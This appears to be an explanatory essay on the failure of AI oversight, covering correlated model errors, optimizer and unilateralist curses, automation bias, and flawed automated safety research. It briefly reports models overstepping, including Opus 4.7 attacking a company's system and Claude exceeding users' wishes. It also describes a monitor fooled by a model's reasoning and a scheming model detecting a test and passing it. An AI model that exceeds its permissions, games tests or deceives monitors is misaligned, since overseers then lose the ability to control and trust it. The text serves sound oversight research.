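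Real models do much worse than this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and took a majority vote. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so adding more models to such a panel mostly adds votes for the same mistake.

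The pattern also appears outside law. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed two large collections of multiple-choice answers. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
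| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often. But accurate models also tended to share errors even when they had neither in common. One pair on Helm, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. An overseer therefore can't assume that models from different companies will make independent errors.

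Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. The researchers therefore calculate how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, and measure how far real models exceed that:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

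Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions with four options. If they were independent, they would both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time, so they would agree on about 81.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity score is about 0.46, where 0 means they agree no more than independent models would and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so that a near tie doesn't count as a complete disagreement.

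Goel and colleagues calculated this similarity for 130 models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar errors. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The researchers haven't established its cause.

Both studies may make models look more alike than they are. The expected figures assume that every wrong option is equally tempting, but exam writers include some options to attract people who half understand the subject. Human candidates, too, would agree on wrong answers more often than chance predicts. Tests also contain errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in one large test on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. All 37 chose the same answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. The study traced some of the agreement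 to flaws in the test, so in those cases the models may have agreed on the right answer.

These objections matter less to someone who needs a reliable second opinion. If both models accept the same falsehood, the second won't correct the first, whether they accept it because of their shared training or because it is easy to believe.

The effect is clearest when one model judges another's work. If both make the same mistake, the judge accepts the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the two models had scored 41% and 51% respectively. All nine judges in that study gave higher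 marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The researchers note that this is a correlation, since they could not make a model less similar without also changing its ability.

Shared judgments can also leave people unable to find someone who sees things differently. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. With the language models, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection was an error. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way gains little by applying to another firm.

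### One hundred agents and one storm

Shared errors aren't always worse than independent ones. Suppose 100 AI agents each run a dam, and each has a 1% chance of misjudging an approaching storm and causing its dam to fail. On average, one dam will fail, whether or not the agents' errors are shared. If their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one dam fails, because the chance that all 100 agents judge correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If their errors are fully shared, there is a 99% chance that every dam holds and a 1% chance that they all fail.

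| Outcome | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 dam fails | 63% | 1% |
| At least 10 dams fail | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| All 100 dams fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

Shared errors are far more dangerous than independent ones when a region can cope with one failure but not with ten. For example, emergency crews from 99 towns can help one flooded town, but nobody can help if all 100 flood on the same night. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, independent errors are more dangerous.

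In practice, AI agents will probably make errors of both kinds. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that something misleads all 100 agents, such as a mistake in a shared weather forecast. Each agent also has its own chance of error, which brings its total risk to 1%. Then there is about a 40% chance that at least one dam fails and a 0.5% chance that all of them do. Making the agents more alike would reduce the chance of any failure but increase the chance that every dam fails.

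Copies of one model are the clearest case of shared error, though they don't agree on everything. Their answers tend to differ when the model is guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 did about Kalai's birthday, and to agree when it has a settled misconception. The copies are therefore most likely to all make the same mistake at once when the model is confident in it.

Shared errors also make test results look better than they are. The earlier estimate that ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,001 takes about 3,000 safe runs assumed that the runs were independent. If 3,000 copies of a model face the same situation and all react the same way, the engineers learn about as much as they would from a single run.

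This evidence is compatible with the finding that errors scatter more on long tasks. Kim's and Goel's teams compared different models, mostly on short questions, while Hägele's team compared repeated attempts by the same model. Two models could share a misconception about which valve to close and also make unrelated slips during a day-long repair. Comparing their work would catch many of the slips but could miss the shared misconception, leaving the wrong valve closed.

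### Picking the plan that looks best

When the reservoir system compared 100 plans, its one wrong estimate made it choose a dangerous plan. The same problem arises even when every estimate is only slightly uncertain and none is biased towards optimism.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed. Suppose a system compares three plans that are each worth 0. Its estimates have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so it is as likely to underrate a plan as to overrate it. But it chooses the plan with the highest of the three estimates, which averages 0.85, so it overestimates the value of its chosen plan by 0.85 on average.

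A wider search increases the disappointment. The best-looking of 10 equally worthless plans has an average estimate of about 1.5. The figure rises to about 2.5 with 100 plans and about 3.2 with 1,000. The individual estimates are no less accurate than before, but the system has more chances to find one that is far too high.

The curse is weaker when some plans really are better than others, because merit then has more influence on the choice and luck has less. Smith and Winkler calculated the effect for three plans with equal gaps between their true values. Their original figures were too low because of an error in the simulation, which they fixed a year later after a reader pointed it out. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give these results:

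| Gap between plans | Average disappointment | As first published | Chance of choosing the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

A system can therefore choose the best plan most of the time and still overestimate how good it is. The overestimate does no harm if the system has to carry out one of the plans anyway. It matters when the system could do nothing instead, because a plan that is worse than doing nothing may look much better than doing nothing.

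### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a view of what such plans are usually worth. The less reliable the estimate, the more the system should move it towards the prior. If the prior is centred on 0 and both distributions are bell curves, the adjusted value is

adjusted value = estimate × (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

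When both variances are 1, the system should halve every estimate. The highest of 100 estimates would average about 3.5, because the plans now differ in true value as well as estimation error. The chosen plan's true value would average about 1.8, matching the adjusted estimate. Searching through 100 plans is still worthwhile, because a plan picked at random would be worth 0 on average.

If some estimates are less reliable than others, the adjustment can change which plan has the highest value. Suppose a familiar plan has an estimated value of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5, and a novel plan has an estimated value of 2.5 with a standard error of 2. If true values have a variance of 1, the adjusted values are 1.2 for the familiar plan and 0.5 for the novel one.

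The system also needs a source for its prior. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that the 2006 paper and a similar one the statistician published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This approach can use the whole set of estimates to judge how much the true values vary. If 100 estimates have a variance of 2 and the errors have a variance of 1, the true values probably have a variance of about 1. If the estimates have a variance of only 1, the differences between plans may be entirely noise.

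Shrinking fails when a system is wrong about its own reliability. Suppose it believes that its estimate for the novel plan has a standard error of 0.5, when the true figure is 2. It will then lower the plan's value from 2.5 to 2.0 instead of to 0.5, and will choose the novel plan over the familiar one. The system's calibration may be poorest for plans unlike anything it has seen.

The prior can also be wrong. If the reservoir system bases its prior on the old survey, shrinking will make it discount a new reading that suggests a crack. If all 100 plans rely on the same survey, the error affects every estimate, and comparing the estimates won't reveal it. The formula also assumes that errors follow a bell curve. A plan that usually works well but has a 1% chance of bursting the dam doesn't fit that assumption, and modestly reducing its estimated value may not rule it out.

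Another safeguard is to have a second system assess the winning plan. If the plan is worth 0 and the second system's errors are independent of the first's, its estimate will average 0, even though the first system's averaged 2.5. But if the two systems' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second estimate will average 1.25 and seem to confirm that the plan is good. Selection and shared errors make each other worse because the first system tends to choose plans it has overrated, and the second is prone to some of the same mistakes.

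### One mistaken well-wisher

In 1859, an Australian landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England. He reportedly said they could do little harm and might provide "a touch of home". Many other people could have released rabbits but hadn't, and their restraint made no difference once he did. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a problem for groups of well-meaning agents. If any member of a group can start a project alone, the decision effectively belongs to whoever has the highest opinion of the project. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated the item's worth.

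In their model, every agent wants to go ahead only if the project would benefit everyone. Each estimates its value with an independent error. If *p* is the chance that one agent wrongly considers a harmful project good, the chance that at least one of *N* agents does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose the project's true value is −1, the agents' errors have a standard deviation of 1, and no agent is selfish or biased in favour of action. A single agent will approve the project about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and about 97% with 20.

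The curse can also block good projects. If every member of a group has a veto, a project needs the approval of whoever thinks worst of it. An AI system that can halt a vaccination programme on its own could do great harm by stopping an effective one.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should follow a *principle of conformity* and become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, make allowance for the curse when they judge the project, or let the group decide. The normal distribution gives these results for a group of five:

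| Rule | Project worth −1 goes ahead | Project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One member, fixed in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| Any of these rules, if all five share the same error | 16% | 84% |

Voting corrects errors very well when they are independent but does nothing when every voter shares them. Bostrom and colleagues say that a vote reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. Five copies of one model might all approve a harmful project, and their unanimity would look like strong evidence in its favour. However, copies that always agree avoid the unilateralist's curse, because none of them is more optimistic than the others.

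Agents that can't communicate can protect themselves by raising the threshold that a project's estimated value must meet before they act. In the paper's example, the true values of projects follow a bell curve centred on 0, with the same spread as the errors. The best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduces the chance that any of four agents starts the project worth −1 from 50% to 9%. At least one of them still starts a project worth +1 about 94% of the time.

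*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues on similar grounds that the curse doesn't affect all agents, since those who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. This holds in the paper's model, but it requires an agent to realise that others have the same choice and may have decided against acting. Opus 4.7 hardly ever questioned whether it was allowed to attack the company's system, so it had little reason to wonder what anyone else would have decided.

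If only agents with the means to carry out a project can vote on it, the result will favour the project. Bostrom and colleagues point out that those who thought it was a bad idea may never have developed the means. They suggest that in some cases everyone the project would affect should have a say.

Conformity also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses the 2016 paper's concession that history doesn't clearly support the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Dissidents also started much of what people now regard as progress.

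Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also suggest that past scholars were often too deferential, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Neither reply settles how cautious a new group of AI agents should be, since that depends on whether they are already too eager or too reluctant to act. An agent trained to keep going until it finishes a task seems more likely to be too eager.

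Suppose 100 agents advise on filling the reservoir, and only one notices signs of a crack. The others rely on the old survey, so they outvote it and the water rises. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for letting the group decide is "comply in action, defy in thought", so the lone agent can still tell the engineers what it has seen. Its warning will save the town only if an engineer takes it more seriously than the other agents' 99 reports that the dam is sound.

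## Why overseers miss the errors of a system they trust

An engineer who has read thousands of correct reports from a dam's AI agents will probably read the next one less carefully. Her attention is limited, and she has had little reason to check the reports closely. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output when other evidence should raise doubts. People also give more important work to systems they trust, so an overseer may be least alert when an error would do the most damage.

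### Fewer errors, more misses

An error does harm only if the overseer misses it, so

harm rate = error rate × miss rate

Suppose an AI system gets 5% of its decisions wrong and its overseer misses 30% of the errors. Then 1.5% of decisions cause harm. An upgrade cuts the error rate to 1%, but the overseer comes to trust the system so much that she misses 90% of its errors. The system now makes a fifth as many errors, but the harm rate has fallen only to 0.9%.

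| | Error rate | Miss rate | Decisions | Harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 5% | 30% | 1,000 | 15 |
| After it, with the same attention | 1% | 30% | 1,000 | 3 |
| After it, with more trust | 1% | 90% | 1,000 | 9 |
| After it, with more trust and twice the work | 1% | 90% | 2,000 | 18 |

Total harm is higher than before the upgrade if the overseer increases the work she delegates by more than two-thirds. By then she prevents very little harm. Removing her would raise the number of harmful decisions only from 9 in 1,000 to 10.

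Some loss of attention is reasonable. If checking a decision takes a minute and an undetected error takes an hour to fix, checking saves time only when more than 1 decision in 60 is wrong. At an error rate of 1%, checking every decision wastes time. But an engineer who forms her habits on decisions like these may apply them to one where an error could burst a dam.

Her own experience will also mislead her. After the upgrade, the system makes 10 errors in every 1,000 decisions and she catches one. Unless she learns of the other nine some other way, she will estimate the error rate at 0.1% rather than 1%, which will seem to justify checking even less.

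After an upgrade, an overseer can miss a larger share of a system's errors even if she works as hard as ever. Suppose that before the upgrade the system made glaring errors in 4% of decisions, of which she missed 15%, and subtle errors in 1%, of which she missed 90%. Overall, she missed 30% of its errors. If the upgrade removes only the glaring errors and she stays just as attentive, she will miss 90% of those that remain. Telling her to concentrate won't help much in that case, because she needs better information.

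### Why honesty tests pass false beliefs

Liars have to keep their story separate from what they know, so they often give themselves away, for example by contradicting themselves, avoiding follow-up questions or hiding records. The hotel assistant with the old map would readily answer every question and hand over the map if asked.

A lie detector compares a statement with the speaker's belief, as *The MASK Benchmark* does for language models. The reservoir system would pass, because it believes its figure of 0.01% for the risk of a burst. Asking again would produce the same figure, and so would a perfect reading of the system's internal activity. The error is in the survey, so the engineers can find it only by checking the figure against the dam itself.

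Even a perfect lie detector could lead an overseer to miss more falsehoods. Suppose a system's statements include 10 lies and 10 sincere errors, and an engineer misses 30% of these falsehoods, or six. She then installs a detector that removes all 10 lies. If she keeps checking as carefully as before, she will miss only three errors. But if the system's record of honesty makes her relax until she misses 90% of its errors, she will miss nine.

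Automated overseers can have the same weakness, as when a monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that everything it attacked was simulated.

### Experts who follow wrong advice

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experimental evidence and found that people become complacent about an automated task when other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, leads people both to overlook problems that a system doesn't report and to follow its advice when it is wrong. Experts were susceptible as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

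A later experiment deliberately built up trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
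|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong.

Language models have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after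 statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the drop was about 28 points per case.

Both studies compare wrong advice with right advice, so they don't show how the physicians would have done with no advice. Part of the gap in performance may come from right advice helping the physicians rather than from wrong advice misleading them.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having physicians answer twice. First, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the answer and sources from CORA, an AI system that searches medical literature, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

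In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. When none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, physicians kept their first answer 23 times out of 25. When at least one source did seem to support it, they kept their first answer only 8 times out of 23.

The physicians had good reason to look at the sources. CORA was right about 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question thought a source supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. But this made the sources more persuasive in the few cases where they appeared to support a false answer. The numbers are small, and a physician who had already been persuaded by CORA may have been more inclined to see support for its answer.

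An overseer who agrees with a wrong system may have reached the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who couldn't.

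That difference might be due to chance. The doctors behind the 38.8% never saw the suggestions, so they couldn't have been deferring to them. They found the same wrong diagnosis plausible on their own. A human overseer can therefore share an AI system's errors, much as a second model can. The company that makes the assistant took part in the research.

### Approving what a coding agent does

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

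If only 1 request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. To measure how many dangerous commands people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

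The overseers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. These are miss rates of about 83% and 95%, so the 90% miss rate in the earlier example is realistic for this kind of work.

Anthropic published the results to support making an automated checker the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects. People might review more carefully when a mistake could destroy their own work, but they might also be in more of a hurry to finish it.

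### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system relied on software that nobody suspected was deceptive. On 23 March, a Patriot battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Barry Main and David Rhys Williams, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* recounts. Two days later, a battery locked on to an American F-16. The following week, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, according to SpaceNews.

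From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined the Patriot's performance. According to MIT Technology Review, the board found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that their operators had learned in training to trust the software. The board said that defending against heavy missile attacks would have required such a design. The equipment for telling friend from foe "performed very poorly", and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft. Even an alert operator would have had little information to use in challenging the software.

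The expected attacks never came. According to the Board's figures, reported by SpaceNews, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, and Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles. If the software recognised every missile but mistook 1 friendly flight in 10,000 for one, it would raise about four false alarms and nine correct ones, so about 3 in 10 alarms would be for friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same four false alarms would have been fewer than 1 in 200.

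The error rate in this example is invented, and many flights never came near a battery. But the example shows how software could deserve an operator's trust in the war the Army had planned for and become dangerous to trust in the war it fought, even if its accuracy stayed the same. Operators who were taught how reliable the software was, but not what that reliability depended on, would have been unprepared for the change.

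Hawley, a psychologist, led the Army's efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant after the shootdowns. The introduction to Hawley's 2017 report attributes the shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures". The Board called for more operator involvement and control. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that an Army Research Laboratory team had already recommended more effective operator control and reassessing how much expertise the job requires.

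Giving operators more control helps only if they have the time and information to use it. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, suggested much stricter rules on when the Patriot could fire, which would rely less on operators' vigilance. He told the Los Angeles Times that such rules were needed if the system couldn't tell a plane from a missile, since nearly any aircraft over Iraq was bound to be American or British.

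### When people ignore good advice

Making people more suspicious also does harm, because many already reject advice they should take. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and more than 9,000 patients in Kenya. Clinical officers provide much of the country's primary care. The trial compared officers who had a language model checking their records as they worked with officers who did not.

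Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert and rated its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the experts considered the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified. The model improved the quality of diagnoses and treatment plans in the officers' notes, but the trial found no significant difference in how often treatment failed.

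*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

People without medical training also have trouble using a model's knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, language models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. When 1,298 members of the public worked through the same scenarios, those using the models identified them in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The researchers blamed the way people and models interacted. For example, a person who leaves out a symptom can get a bad answer from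 a very capable system even if they don't trust it too much.

Automation bias may also be less of a concern in everyday practice than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors in a real-world trial were adopting a chatbot's assessments. Their notes were almost impossible to tell apart from those of doctors who worked without it. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot, but the notes would look the same if they had ignored it.

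The skin-disease study shows how over-trust and under-trust can occur together. By Chanda and colleagues' counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, and physicians who saw its answers were right in 82.6%. On average, the physicians would have done better by copying it every time. But in 94% of the decisions, either CORA's answer or the physician's initial answer was right, so a physician who always knew when to defer would have been more accurate than CORA or the physicians in the study. Copying CORA every time would also have meant accepting its errors in the 31 cases where physicians correctly resisted it, and overseers are there to catch such errors.

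### Showing how sure the system is

Overseers could check doubtful outputs more closely if they knew which ones were doubtful. But a model that is 60% sure of one answer and 95% sure of another may explain both in the same assured tone, and a reader may then be 85% confident in each.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compares a model's confidence in its own answers with people's confidence in the model. It measures the difference in how well each matches the model's accuracy, called the *calibration gap*, and the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed for all three models tested when the researchers chose the type of explanation to fit the model's confidence, but people's confidence still generally matched accuracy less well than the models' did.

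*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians, tested a more explicit warning. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating averaged the judgments of three models from other families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

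The trial didn't test the benchmark figure and the traffic light separately, so it isn't clear which helped. It also used planted errors, so it doesn't show how well the traffic light would work on mistakes that models make naturally. If the other three models share the false belief, the light will be green, and the physician may look less closely than she would with no light.

A system's own confidence is also only a rough guide to its errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that on realistic factual questions the AUROC of models' confidence usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%. An overseer who rechecked the doubtful answers instead of discarding them would have to go through at least 600 of every 1,000.

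Explaining the system's reasoning does not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### Judging before seeing the answer

An overseer who writes down her own judgment before seeing the system's answer can't simply adopt that answer. If the two disagree, she also knows that at least one of them is wrong. The reservoir engineers could have inspected the dam themselves before asking the system about it.

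The evidence for this remedy is limited. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians used an AI system for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither automatically did better than the AI system alone. The summary doesn't report whether making their own diagnosis first helped physicians resist wrong advice.

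The skin-disease study suggests that any protection gained by answering first is incomplete. All of its physicians committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, but in 15 of 23 cases they switched from a correct answer to one that a source seemed to support. Chanda and colleagues had no comparison group that saw CORA's answer first, so the physicians might have done even worse without this step.

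Judging first also takes away much of the labour the system saves. A hospital could require it for a few diagnoses with serious consequences, but a programmer can't decide independently on each of the hundreds of commands an agent might run in an afternoon.

### A second model as checker

In the study with 1,053 testers, Anthropic also used a second model to check commands automatically. This checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't change with session length. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed.

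Together, the testers and the checker would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the checker alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the checker's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the checker allowed. They caught only six, so the commands the checker missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who used the checker may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

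Anthropic reports that the checker did somewhat worse on a small set of real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, a mistake that closer attention would not have corrected.

People can become complacent about the checker too. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but even the testers who had seen few requests missed about five in six dangerous commands. Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions might help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Users probably reject some plans as a matter of taste rather than because they are dangerous, so the difference doesn't measure vigilance alone.

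Organisations can measure vigilance directly by planting errors, as the vendor did. Planted errors also give overseers feedback that real misses don't, because whoever planted them can tell the overseers which ones they missed. At the dam, a supervisor could occasionally slip a false reading into the reports and keep the gates locked until the engineer had either spotted it or been told.

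## Honest but flawed AI work on AI safety

AI companies are starting to give AI safety research to their own models, and a well-meaning model could produce a study that looks sound but is wrong. Such an error can be hard to catch because often nobody knows the right answer yet, whereas a supervisor who slips a false reading into a dam report knows the true one and can tell whether the engineer caught it. If the model's overseers believe the study and build a more powerful system on it, they could end up trusting a dangerous system with important work.

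Christiano wrote that an aligned assistant could still make mistakes, including building an unaligned AI system by accident. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, has argued that plausible but wrong safety research by AI systems is more likely to lead to disaster than deliberate deception by an AI system.

### From a file name to a dangerous successor

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), describes how honest AI agents could produce flawed safety research. In its scenario, a company uses each generation of AI agents to study whether the next one is safe. The work feeds into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely the next generation is to be free of *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys the new generation.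 The paper assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves.

In one example, an agent writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the file name can tell that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

Suppose the next model does have a hidden aim, reads the file name and behaves perfectly. People would have several chances to catch the error:

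| Step | How someone could catch the error | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the test | A reviewer reads the code and the file names | The reviewer looks for mistakes that people make |
| The new model passes | Researchers try the test on a model they have deliberately trained to scheme | That model may be too weak to notice the file name |
| The agent reports that the new model is safe | A second team writes its own test | The second team may use copies of the same agent |
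| Agents combine this result with others | Someone works out which results depend on the same test | There may be hundreds of results |
| The overseers approve the assessment | They ask for a different kind of evidence | The agents have been right many times before |
| The company deploys the new model | A monitor notices harmful behaviour | The first clear sign may be the disaster itself |

The error is easiest to fix at the start, when someone only has to rename a file. After deployment, the new model helps to study its own successor. It has a reason to sabotage that work, because an honest error by the previous generation of agents allowed it to have a bad motive.

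The company also has to get its assessment right every time. If each assessment has an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such error over ten generations is about 40%.

### Work that is easy to check and work that isn't

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people judge it. In "number go up" work, people check whether a measurement has improved, such as how often a model gives in to a user's false belief. In "normal science", they judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, and later experiments can prove them wrong. In "conceptual research", neither experiments nor mathematical proofs can settle a question in time, so people can only think and argue about it.

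Carlsmith's main examples of conceptual research are philosophy, predictions about the far future and some political debates. But some safety research is conceptual too, such as working out new ways in which AI could become dangerous. Writing a *safety case*, the argument that a particular system is safe to use, is also partly conceptual.

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

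A company that is wrong about the safety of a powerful AI system may not get a second chance, whereas physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without hurting anyone. Carlsmith contrasts safety errors with mistakes in research on making AI more capable, where a company might ruin a training run but can try again. A comment on LessWrong's copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that people can ultimately use revenue or chip production to check whether capabilities have improved, but can evaluate alignment only through their own fallible judgment.

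Safety researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the powerful system. An AI agent doing this work can run a test flawlessly and still be wrong about what the result means.

Carlsmith describes three ways research by AI could mislead people without any scheming. The AI might play to its evaluators' biases, which he calls sycophancy; it might cheat to get a good evaluation; or its evaluators might have no idea how to assess its work. Cheating is hard to call honest, but sycophancy can be honest, because a model trained on evaluators' approval may sincerely come to believe what they like to hear.

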